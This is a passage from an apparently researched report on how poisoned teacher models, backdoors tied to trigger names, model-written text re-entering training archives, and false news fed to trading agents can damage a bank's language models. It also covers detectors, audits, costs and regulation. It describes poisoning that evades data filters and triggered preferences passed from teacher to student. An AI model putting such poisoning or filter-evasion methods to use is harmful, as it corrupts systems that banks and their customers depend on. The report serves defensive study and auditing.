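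The attack also survived 11 defences applied to the data, including filters set up with exact knowledge of what to look for. In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model rewrite every answer had a larger effect than the "marginal reductions" Draganov and colleagues describe, at least for some targets. With GPT-4.1 mini as the student, it cut mentions of Reagan to 24%, compared with 78% after randomly deleting a tenth of the data. But mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

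The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples was about as effective as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Adding clean examples should therefore weaken this attack, though it does little against the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. Both sets were 40% poisoned, which is very high, and the study doesn't establish what share would be safe.

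### Whether a teacher's poison reaches the student

A teacher model may have been trained on poisoned data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned teachers by ordinary methods and searched the data those teachers generated. The attacks worked on the teachers, but less than 0.1% of the generated data contained poison.

Liang and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary poison affects answers on only a few subjects, and the prompts developers use to generate data rarely cover those subjects. In the prompt collections they examined, at most 0.24% of prompts were relevant to the attack. They argue that poisoning as much as 40% of the teacher's data wouldn't change this, because the attacker doesn't control the prompts.

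The explanation is convincing for general-purpose data, but a bank's prompts are mostly about companies. Suppose a poisoned teacher labels 20,000 headlines for the bank, and 60 of them mention Norvale, the company whose name is the trigger. The teacher could label all 60 falsely. That is only 0.3% of the set, but by the Llama equation, about 33 poisoned examples would be enough for a set of that size. The comparison is rough because the equation describes a different attack. Still, a tiny share of poison in generated data doesn't show that the student is safe. In a set as large as Nomura's 1.44 million examples, 0.1% would be 1,440 poisoned examples.

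To guard against a backdoor in the teacher, the bank could replace each company's name with "the company" before sending it headlines, then restore the names afterwards. A backdoor tied to Norvale's name would then usually not activate. People could label the headlines that make no sense without the name.

Liang and colleagues also found that specially designed poison can spread through generated data and affect the student about as strongly as the teacher.

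### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Several methods can suppress an inherited trait once the bank knows what it is, but a bank that suspects a teacher usually doesn't know which trait to look for. In one such method, Liu and colleagues measured a student's movement towards a known trait during training and penalised excessive movement. This cut malicious answers in a Qwen student from 29.55% to 6.45% with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task.

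Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, starts without that knowledge. One teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. They then compare how the parameters changed. A skill such as arithmetic should matter much more for some tasks than for others, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy by a similar amount. STIFLE therefore looks for changes that are consistent, even if they are small:

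direction = *S*⁻¹ × average change

*S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets. When the changes are uncorrelated, the method divides each average change by its variance. Suppose the change linked to a trait averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the change linked to a skill averages 5 with a variance of 4. Dividing gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the method puts almost all the weight on the trait, even though the skill's average change was five times as large.

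The researchers tested this on animal preferences in one Qwen model. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a model trained on a tenth. The preference disappeared, and performance on the task hardly changed. When they shifted the model much further along the same direction, it began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. An investigator could identify the trait this way without guessing it first.

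STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs access to the student's parameters, and the tests used students with the same base model as the teacher. Egan and colleagues haven't tested it on backdoors. These may break its main assumption, because a trait that appears only with a trigger may not necessarily affect all of the teacher's datasets in the same way.

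### Vetting the teacher and auditing the student

Before the teacher generates any data, the bank should test it with the same paired company prompts and backdoor tests it uses on its own models. Gisler and colleagues suggest that testing the teacher directly may still work where inspecting its text fails. These tests won't reveal everything, since Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees.

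The instructions to the teacher need checking as well. Most of the biased teachers in these experiments were ordinary models given a few sentences telling them what to love. A bank that tells its teacher to write as an enthusiastic adviser who believes in the bank's own funds may accidentally create the same kind of biased teacher. Deleting every mention of the funds from the teacher's answers might not stop the student from inheriting the preference.

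The provenance record for each generated example should include the teacher's exact version, the full instructions, the sampling settings and the date. A model's name is not precise enough, because Tang and colleagues found that snapshots of one model from different points in its pretraining differed in how well they passed on a preference. The bank should also store the unfiltered answers, because suppliers withdraw models and services. Van der Weijden and colleagues, for example, couldn't repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiments because the fine-tuning service was no longer available.

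A teacher from another family is still the better choice if the quality is similar, particularly for bare labels and numbers, where the evidence is strongest. But a student from any family can learn visible errors, such as a teacher's claim that municipal bonds are free of risk. Using two unrelated teachers for different parts of the data would also limit the share that comes from either, which should help against attacks like Phantom Transfer.

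To audit the student, the bank can train a second student for comparison, using the same prompts and settings but answers from a different teacher. If the paired prompts show a much larger bias towards Norvale in one student than in the other, the teachers are the most likely reason. The bank should repeat both training runs with different random seeds before drawing that conclusion, because transfer varied widely between runs in several of the studies.

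The audit should use prompts in the same format as the training data, as well as everyday questions. Egan and colleagues found that students trained on step-by-step reasoning showed little of the teacher's preference when asked directly, but more when the question also asked for reasoning. A student of a model like DeepSeek-R1 could pass a test that asks for one-word answers and still favour a company when it writes out an analysis.

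The bank should also test the student on companies that resemble the one it suspects. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to like emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". A trait other than the teacher's own gained the most in 75.3% of their evaluations. That is less than the roughly 97% expected by chance, since each evaluation compared 30 traits, but an auditor who checked only the teacher's exact preference would still often miss the largest change. For Norvale, the related names might be its subsidiaries or other companies in its sector.

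It is also worth asking the student model simple questions. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their favourite things, a judge model flagged something odd in every test of the basic pro-Reagan attack. But it also flagged 30% of tests on a clean model, and it did much worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

If the student fails the audit and the comparison points to the teacher, the bank should remove all of that teacher's text and train again. Searching for the responsible examples is unlikely to work, since even filtering with knowledge of the attack missed nearly all such examples.

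## Keep the model's own output from returning unnoticed

Text from a bank's own model can enter the training data without anyone deciding to use it, whereas a bank that trains a student model on a teacher model's answers does so knowingly. The model drafts research notes, summarises filings, labels complaints and flags suspicious payments, and staff file the results with everything else. When the bank retrains the model a year later, its software collects these files, often with no record of which ones the model wrote.

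### How a wrong label becomes evidence for itself

Suppose a customer complains that a criminal tricked her into sending money, and the model labels the complaint "payment error" instead of "fraud". Because of the label, the complaint goes to the payments team, which replies with its standard letter about payment errors and closes the case. The file now contains a label, a team name and a letter that all indicate a payment error, but all three result from the model's one mistake. A person who checks the label against the file will probably accept it.

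The bank's tests can also miss the mistake. Suppose the model mislabels 80 of 400 fraud complaints and staff correct eight, which leaves 72 wrong labels in the archive. If the next model learns to reproduce the archived labels exactly, it will recognise about 82% of similar fraud complaints (328 of 400). But if the bank tests it against the archived labels, it will score 100%, because those labels don't mark the other 72 complaints as fraud.

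A mistake in a model-written summary can spread to other documents. If the model writes that Norvale's loss widened when it actually narrowed, an analyst may repeat the claim in a research note, and a colleague may paraphrase the note in an email to clients. The next training set then contains three documents that make the same false claim in different words, so duplicate removal is unlikely to merge them.

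### Frauds that nobody investigated

A model that flags payments has another problem, because the bank mainly learns whether the flagged payments were fraudulent. In an invented example, a million payments include 600 that thieves made with stolen card details and 400 that scammers persuaded customers to make. The model flags 90% of the card frauds and 5% of the scams, and investigators check every payment the model flags.

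| Type of fraud | Actual cases | Flagged and confirmed | Never investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card details | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Scams | 400 | 20 | 380 |

Scams make up 40% of real fraud but only 3.6% of the confirmed cases. If the bank records every unflagged payment as legitimate, its training data will contain 19 scams marked as legitimate for each one marked as fraud. The next model will learn that such payments are usually safe and may flag even fewer of them.

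Victims will report some of the missed frauds, so the bank should wait several months before it records a payment as legitimate. It should also investigate some payments that the model did not flag. A purely random sample is inefficient, since 10,000 unflagged payments would include only about four frauds. The bank can sample more heavily where it suspects that the model misses fraud, such as first payments to a new recipient, and use weights to correct for the uneven sampling. If it investigates one in 50 of those payments, each fraud it finds counts as 50 when it estimates the total or trains the next model.

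### How quickly the archive fills

Assume that people wrote all 50 million documents in the imagined bank's corpus, and that each year the bank adds 5 million documents by people and 15 million by models. After *t* years, the model-written share of the archive is

15*t* ÷ (50 + 20*t*)

| Years | Human-written (millions) | Model-written (millions) | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 15 | 21% |
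| 2 | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 3 | 65 | 45 | 41% |
| 5 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 150 | 60% |

The model-written share also depends heavily on the training window. To keep its model current, the bank might train only on documents from the last two years. After three years, that window would contain 10 million human-written documents and 30 million model-written ones, so the model-written share would be 75% instead of 41%. The bank would have moved most of the way from accumulation to replacement, even though it had deleted no files.

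It could stay current without discarding so much human text. If it trained on all 65 million human-written documents and only the last two years of model output, the model-written share would be 32%. To keep that share at 10%, it could admit about 7 million model-written documents. The true shares would be higher if models also wrote some of the 5 million documents that arrive each year under a person's name.

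### Press releases and complaints

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 537,413 corporate press releases and 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They estimated how much of each collection a language model had written or substantially modified, without classifying individual documents.

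*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) uses the same method and describes it as treating the text as a mixture. For any one word, this means

frequency in the collection = (1 − *α*) × frequency in human text + *α* × frequency in model text

where *α* is the model-written share. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of model sentences and 2% of the sentences in a collection of press releases. Then *α* is (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%. The actual method uses many words and chooses the *α* that makes the whole collection most probable.

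To measure the method's error, Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures with known amounts of human and model text. The estimates were always too high, by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points for complaints and 2.1 to 3.3 for press releases. The last column below subtracts the error they found at similar shares of model text.

| Text | Latest month | Published estimate | After subtracting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
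| Complaints | August 2024 | 17.7% | about 16% |
| Newswire press releases | September 2024 | 23.8% | about 21% |
| PRNewswire press releases | September 2024 | 16.5% | about 13% |

The adjusted figures could still be too low because the method cannot reliably detect model-written text that people have edited heavily, or text from a model that imitates people well. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound. The same limitation makes the levelling-off they saw in 2024 hard to interpret, since companies may have stopped adopting the tools or the tools' output may have become harder to detect.

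If models wrote a fifth of the 5 million documents a year that the bank counts as human, the model-written share after three years would be 44% instead of 41%, and the share in the two-year window would be 80% instead of 75%. In this example, the bank's own output therefore matters far more than model-written text from outside. The reverse would be true for a bank that produced little model text but bought a lot of press releases.

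### Company filings and analysts' reports

Filings and analysts' reports seem to contain less model-written text, but there is less evidence about them. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites an informal analysis that found signs of it in the prepared remarks on earnings calls but few in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) applied Pangram, a commercial detector, to 32,516 analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024 and found model-written parts in 105 of them (0.3%). The researchers chose Pangram because it rarely flags human-written text, so the true figure may be higher, and results from those years are weak evidence about 2026.

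Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than five million sentences from US companies' risk disclosures, which found that the number of AI-generated sentences rose 38% after ChatGPT's release. The starting level is unstated, so the share of AI-generated sentences could still be small. A 38% rise from 2%, for example, would bring it only to 2.8%. Many of the sentences that the researchers counted as AI-generated before ChatGPT's release were probably false alarms. Fortune (2026), citing Barron's, reports that 208 corporate documents used the phrasing "it's not X, it's Y" in 2025, but this count isn't a reliable measure of AI writing because people write that way too.

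Companies are using AI tools for financial reporting. The chipmaker ON Semiconductor, for example, has used AI to draft its financial reports, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Controllers Council summarises.

Model-generated text can affect a financial model even if every sentence is true. Esade reports that risk disclosures with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but more repetitive and less specific to the company. *More Than Human* found that AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 was more positive, although it did not appear to help managers mislead investors. A sentiment model trained on such text may come to treat a positive tone as normal, and its training data will contain fewer details that distinguish one company's risks from another's.

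Bloomberg Law's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies also draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Removing all model-written text would not solve this problem, since a person may have written the whole filing.

### The web

Two large studies from 2026 counted web pages that a model had written or edited, and their results differed widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots since 2019. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive.

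| Pages | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 24% | 10% |
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Language does not explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages entirely in English, more than three times the Pew figure. Both teams also used the same open version of Pangram. Pew reported the share of pages that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Visokay's team analysed only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, added a second detector for English, and adjusted the counts for the detectors' mistakes. They estimated how often the detectors raised false alarms partly from pages that predate ChatGPT, and how often they missed AI-written text from collections whose authorship was known.

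The adjustment is right in principle, because a raw count includes the detector's false alarms and leaves out whatever it misses. But it relies on the detectors missing about as much on real web pages as in the test collections. The published margin of 22.9–24.4% covers uncertainty within the statistical model and is much narrower than the difference between the two studies' estimates. A bank should probably plan for the higher figure.

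Both figures cover all pages online, including old ones, whereas a bank that updates its corpus every year collects mostly new text. In the Pew sample, 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Pew notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports a count by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that around 50% of new articles have been AI-generated since January 2025.

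The increase is also uneven, which matters for small companies. Visokay and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of it to the websites with the weakest links to the rest of the web, including those of small businesses and local organisations. A page about Norvale on a little-known investment site is more likely to be model-written than a national newspaper's report about the company.

Models that read such pages also write new ones. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with three small models from companies in the US, China and France. The collection started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost evenly between positive, neutral and negative. In each round, every model read a random half of the posts, wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects and added it to the collection. After 60 rounds, the models had written 180 of the 200 posts and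 gave nearly identical answers.

The result is suggestive, but the models read the posts without training on them. Each model also read about ten posts at the start and about 100 at the end. Large random samples from one collection resemble each other more than small ones do, so the answers might have converged somewhat even if people had written every post.

### What detectors and watermarks can do

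In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and on matching passages by four language models. The table applies their results for news articles to the bank's yearly additions, using for each detector the language model whose text it missed most often.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Out of 5 million human documents | Model text missed | Out of 15 million model documents |
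|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 4,000 | 0.33% | 50,000 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.26% | 13,000 | 1.03% | 155,000 |
| GPTZero | 1.00% | 50,000 | 1.67% | 250,000 |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 77.75% | 3.9 million | 14.33% | 2.1 million |

The commercial detectors did very well, and Pangram's errors would hardly affect the bank's totals. But the figures are a best case. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off using the same passages on which they measured its errors. They tested only 300 human news articles and no financial documents, and the language models date from 2025 or earlier.

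Some detectors miss much more model-written text after a "humanizer" tool has reworded it to hide its origin. According to the summary of *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, GPTZero missed around half or more of such text in most categories, while Pangram still caught most of it. The bank's own staff have little reason to use humanizers, but a company that sells fake research might.

Detection also depends on the language and length of the text. Visokay and colleagues did not use their second detector, Binoculars, on non-English pages because it caught only 15% of the model-written text in their multilingual test. They also note that detectors are weakest on short text. No detector can determine whether a person or a model chose the single word "positive", so detection does not protect sentiment labels.

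With a watermark, the model leaves a signal in the text as it writes. In one common design, a secret key picks half of the possible words at each step, and the model slightly favours them. Ordinary text would contain about 100 such words in every 200, give or take seven, so a 200-word note that contains 130 is very unlikely to be the result of chance. A 20-word headline with the same proportion would contain 13, which is weak evidence because chance alone would give about ten, give or take two.

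A watermark helps the bank recognise text from its own model after someone has copied it into another document. It does not help with text from models that have no watermark or whose watermark key the bank doesn't hold, and thorough rewriting weakens the signal. Neither a watermark nor a detector shows whether text is true, and an analyst's careless note can do more damage than a model's accurate summary.

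### Label the output at the start

If the bank labels its own model's output when the model produces it, the bank does not need to detect that output later. The label should hold the same details the bank records for a teacher's answers, plus the source document. The bank should store the label in both the file and the provenance record. When staff move text between systems, the software should copy the label too.

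Some labels will get lost when people copy and paste, so the bank can keep a log of everything its model writes and search new documents for long passages that match the log. This search should produce far fewer false alarms than a detector, although it misses paraphrases. For documents from outside, the bank can use a detector to estimate the model-written share of each source and use that estimate to decide which sources to limit.

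Drafts belong in a separate store that the training software cannot read. A draft should leave that store only after a named person approves it, and the record should show what that person did. If the bank saves the draft beside the approved version, it can see whether the analyst changed "widened" to "narrowed", rewrote the whole note or changed nothing.

Corrections are especially useful for training because they show where the model goes wrong. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, since the reviewer may have checked every figure or none. If somebody approves 200 summaries in an hour, the bank should treat them as unchecked model output, even if they are marked as approved.

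The bank should keep the 50 million original documents, with their dates, in a read-only archive. Visokay and colleagues estimate that model-written text was rare on the web before 2022, so for documents older than that, the date is better evidence of human authorship than any detector's result. The bank should add later documents to this archive only if it has good evidence of who wrote them, such as an edit history. The fact that an email came from an employee's account is not enough evidence that the employee wrote it.

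Finally, the bank needs test cases with labels that the model's output has not influenced. It could draw 2,000 complaints at random each year and have people label them from the customer's words, without seeing the model's label, the name of the team that handled the complaint or the closing letter. In the earlier example, about 80 of these would concern fraud, which is enough to distinguish a model that finds 82% of them from one that finds nearly all. The bank must keep these cases out of every training run, including later ones, or the test will gradually come to measure what the model has memorized.

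### Synthetic records made on purpose

Banks also create artificial records deliberately, because privacy rules restrict how they share customers' payment records or because they have too few real examples of a crime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, set up a Synthetic Data Expert Group in 2023 to examine such uses. For one project on money laundering, the FCA worked with the Alan Turing Institute and two companies to build artificial transaction data. They started from anonymised bank records and added known laundering patterns, so that firms could test their detection systems without handling customers' real payment records.

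The FCA's work on checking artificial data covers fidelity, utility and privacy. For transaction records, fidelity means that amounts, timings and links between accounts resemble those in real data. To check utility, a bank can train one detector on artificial records and another on real ones, then compare how much real laundering each catches. Privacy checks test whether someone could recover a customer's details from the artificial records.

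Records that pass these checks can still be incomplete. Experts can only add laundering methods they already know, so a detector that does well on the artificial data may still miss a new method. The records also need to be permanently labeled as artificial. If a test file gets mixed in with real payments, the next fraud model's estimate of how often laundering occurs will depend partly on how many cases someone chose to insert.

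### When trades change the training data

A model's output can return to its training data through prices as well as documents. Suppose the bank labels old headlines by the next day's change in share price. Its model mistakenly scores a dull headline about Norvale as positive, the trading desk buys, and because few people trade the shares, the purchase pushes the price up 2%. In the next training set, the headline is labelled positive because the price rose, so the label seems to confirm the model's mistake even though the mistake caused the rise.

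Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model this kind of feedback across a whole market, where AI systems retrain on prices that their own predictions have moved. The strength of the feedback is

*r* = *φρβ* ÷ *λ*′

Here *φ* is the share of institutions that use AI, *ρ* is how similar their signals are, *β* is how strongly prices feed back into the values the systems are meant to predict, and *λ*′ is the effect of trading on prices. The model multiplies extreme losses by 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.2, a loss of 10% becomes 12.5%. If *β* is zero, losses are not amplified.

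Meng and Chen estimate that *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. Their evidence for the feedback is much weaker than the precise range suggests. They infer *β* from how long prices stay away from estimates of fundamental value, which could happen for many reasons, and they acknowledge that a causal estimate would require an outside event that disrupted AI predictions. They set *φ* at about 0.7 because large investors' holdings have grown more alike, without knowing which investors used AI. The mechanism is plausible, but the data does not show that any financial language model has learned from price moves it caused.

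The bank can limit its own part in the loop without settling that question. It knows when it traded, so it can leave out price labels from days when its orders made up a large part of the trading in a company's stock. It can also measure the price again a few weeks later, when the temporary effect of its purchases has had time to fade.

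## Estimate losses, assign responsibility and restore the model

Bad training data costs a bank money only when somebody acts on the model's output. For example, the fraud team might ignore a stolen payment, a customer might buy an unsuitable fund, or the trading desk might buy too many Norvale shares. The bank then has to find and repair the fault, and do the model's work some other way in the meantime.

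### What an incident might cost

For each use of the model, the bank can estimate

loss = decisions × increase in the error rate × average cost of an error − money recovered

Only the increase in mistakes counts towards the loss, because an undamaged model makes mistakes too. The next table applies this to an invented incident in which the bank uses a damaged model for two months before anyone notices. All figures are assumed, and the bank recovers none of its losses.

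| Loss | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud | 6,000 card frauds; the share caught falls from 90% to 80%; €400 each | €240,000 |
| Compensation for bad advice | 20,000 answers; 3% more are dangerous; one customer in five acts on them and loses €2,500 | €300,000 |
| Trading | A €5 million position in Norvale falls 4% before the desk sells | €200,000 |
| Review of past answers | 20,000 answers at ten minutes each, €60 an hour | €200,000 |
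| Repair | Investigation, retraining and testing | €150,000 |
| Downtime | 20 extra staff for 15 days at €400 a day | €120,000 |

The total is €1.21 million, almost 40% of it for review, repair and downtime. If the bank took six months to notice, the fraud, compensation and review costs would triple, bringing the total to €2.69 million.

To get a yearly expected loss, the bank would have to multiply this figure by the chance of an incident, which nobody knows. It can still decide whether a control is worth buying. Suppose better monitoring costs €50,000 a year and would reveal the fault after two months instead of six. It would save €1.48 million per incident, so it would pay for itself if such incidents happened more than about once in 30 years. That frequency includes both accidental and planted faults, because the monitoring would catch both.

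### Two experiments with misled trading agents

The closest measurements of losses from poisoning come from experiments on trading agents, programs in which a language model reads market data and news and decides what to trade. Two studies fed false text to finished agents without altering any training data, so they show how much money a misled model can lose but not how likely poisoning is.

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, replayed one October's prices for about 100 US stocks to agents that each started with $5,000. The prices were real, but in some runs the researchers replaced the news and social-media posts with invented crises and breakthroughs. These are the results for an agent that chose its own tools:

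| | Without added news | With genuine news | With false news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the month | 7.81% | 11.59% | 5.26% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 4.67% | 4.92% |
| Most money in one stock | 39% | 80% | 77% |

This agent made about $317 less with false news than with genuine news. It still made money, so the harm was missed profit, which a bank would not normally record as an operational loss. The agent took large risks even with genuine news, when it put 80% of its money in one stock.

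Another agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.83% with false news and never put more than 19% of its money in one stock. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed steps partly protected it. That is plausible, but their results for this attack don't include the same agent with genuine news, so it isn't clear how much the false news affected it. The test also covers only one month and leaves out trading costs.

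Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a larger number of separate decisions, about 10,000, on 15 US stocks. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. When they added false information to its news, the agent changed its action or the number of shares 62% of the time. In 150 runs with nothing added, the decision never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the result.

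A larger model gave only partial protection. On five of the strongest false items, GPT-4o-mini changed 65% of its decisions, GPT-4o 44% and GPT-5 45%. None of these models was among the newest when the paper appeared.

To estimate the financial effect, the researchers let the agent trade six stocks over two months of real prices, with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowed money. Each false item that encouraged buying led it to trade about $16,000 of stock, or 80% of what it could spend. A single false item made little difference to the final balance. Repeated false items had larger effects, but not always harmful ones:

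| Repeated false news | Average change in final balance | Range across stocks | Change in largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | +$1,309 | −$698 to +$4,904 | +7.9 percentage points |
| Bad news | −$309 | −$799 to +$353 | −4.1 percentage points |

The agent that acted on false good news made more money on average because most of the six stocks rose. One stock accounts for much of the gain, and without it the average is $590. The agent still took risks that its own strategy would have avoided, and it would have lost heavily if prices had fallen. A bank that checks only its losses could therefore miss a damaged model while the market rises. It should also monitor how much it has invested in each company.

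A poisoned model could be harder to detect than these agents because it may misread a true article and leave nothing false for an investigator to find.

Wang and Saxena suggest limiting how far one unverified item can change a position. A bank could apply a similar limit to any trade that a model recommends. With a limit of 10% of available money, the agent could have traded at most $2,000 after each false item instead of $16,000. The limit doesn't depend on knowing why the model is wrong, so it should also help against poisoning.

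In a test on eight stocks, the most effective defence had three analyst models report to another model that combined their views before the trading decision. This cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 9%, whereas letting the analysts debate left it at 74%. The defence might not work if a bank used the same poisoned model for all the roles, because the analysts could agree on the same mistake, but nobody has tested that.

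### Ten banks, one model

Neither study measured how the agents' own orders would move prices, which matters when many firms depend on the same model. Suppose ten banks each face a 1% chance a year that their model fails badly, meaning that it produces harmful results.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no failures | 90.4% | 99% |
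| Chance of exactly one | 9.1% | 0% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion | 1% |

Sharing a model doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it leads to fewer failures in most years and many more in one year in a hundred. No bank can detect this from its own failure rate, which is 1% either way.

A failure can cost each bank more when it affects several banks at once. If one bank sells €5 million of Norvale shares, the price might fall 4% and the bank would lose €200,000. If ten banks together try to sell €50 million of a thinly traded stock at once, the price might fall 20% and each bank would lose €1 million. The ten banks would also compete for the same investigators and replacement suppliers.

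Most real cases fall between the two columns. Banks with different models may still share a web crawl, a teacher model, a labelling contractor or a news service. Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence either. When Wang and Saxena placed false items among ordinary headlines, four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46–72% of tests, although these rates don't measure how often all four failed on the same item.

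### What supervisors have said

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that if many firms use the same models and data, a shock could affect them as though they were a single institution. The FSB adds that correlations could increase if developers train future models on model-written web text. However, it expects the effect on correlations to be minimal if firms use language models mainly for tasks such as drafting documents, and it notes that customised AI strategies could make markets more diverse.

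The FSB warns that continued reliance on synthetic data reduces the information from the tails of a distribution, which is the loss of rare cases that Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. In the same report, it lists data and model poisoning among the types of cyber attack on AI systems and points out that banks often cannot assess the training data behind a model they buy. The FSB based these warnings on how the technology works and did not measure how often any of this happens in finance.

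In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In a December 2025 report on AI, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, listed the uniformity of models and their dependence on historical data among the features of AI that could increase systemic risk. Poisoned data could cause a common weakness, but so could an honest mistake in a popular model.

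Authorities have little data to test these concerns. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of FSB members, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Many respondents ask firms about outside AI suppliers, but few collect data on whether AI makes firms' decisions more alike. A supervisor could start by asking each bank which base model, teacher models and data suppliers it uses, since the answers would reveal common dependencies that no bank can see alone.

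Recent reports suggest that bank regulators are paying more attention to recovery. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that US examiners were asking banks about suppliers, contingency plans and "kill switches" for stopping an AI system. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* reported in October 2026 that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The June report mainly covers how banks use AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening and how they control data access and suppliers, while the October report concentrates on AI agents and cyber attacks. A bank that can stop and replace a model quickly will also be better prepared for poisoned training data.

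### Duties in the United States

The Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7 in 2011, and it was the main US guidance on financial models until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, 2026. Two other regulators joined in the new guidance. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), distributed it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

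The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers other AI models. It therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that advises customers, but it's less clear whether it covers a language model that only classifies text as "positive", "neutral" or "negative", since the footnote doesn't define generative AI. The bank would be sensible to apply the same practices to both the chatbot and the classifier. The Federal Reserve notes that a bank's own risk management should determine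 the controls for systems outside the guidance.

Several of these practices apply to problems with training data. Validators should assess data quality and compare a model's output with what later happened. They need enough independence to challenge the developers and the influence to get changes made. A bank should also look for risks that affect several models at once, such as those from a shared data source. If the bank has to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

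The OCC later addressed the excluded systems in a November 4, 2026, framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI at banks, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework covers procedures for suspending a system and reversing harmful actions, and records that let a bank reconstruct what the system did. It creates no new requirements, but it helps banks anticipate what examiners may ask.

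The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third regulator behind the April guidance, may also change its technology examinations. It has asked for comments on how to assess banks' responses to incidents and AI threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks since January 17, 2025. It covers financial firms' information technology in general, so it also covers a language model that supports a bank's services. The act makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. A bank that buys a technology service remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations.

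The act requires backups, tested recovery procedures and checks on the integrity of restored data. A bank also needs a plan for leaving any supplier whose services support critical or important functions. The bank must report major technology incidents. The first notice is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. Whether a poisoned model counts as a major incident depends on its effects, such as the number of customers affected and the money lost. The bank should decide in advance who will make that assessment, because the deadlines leave little time to debate it during an incident.

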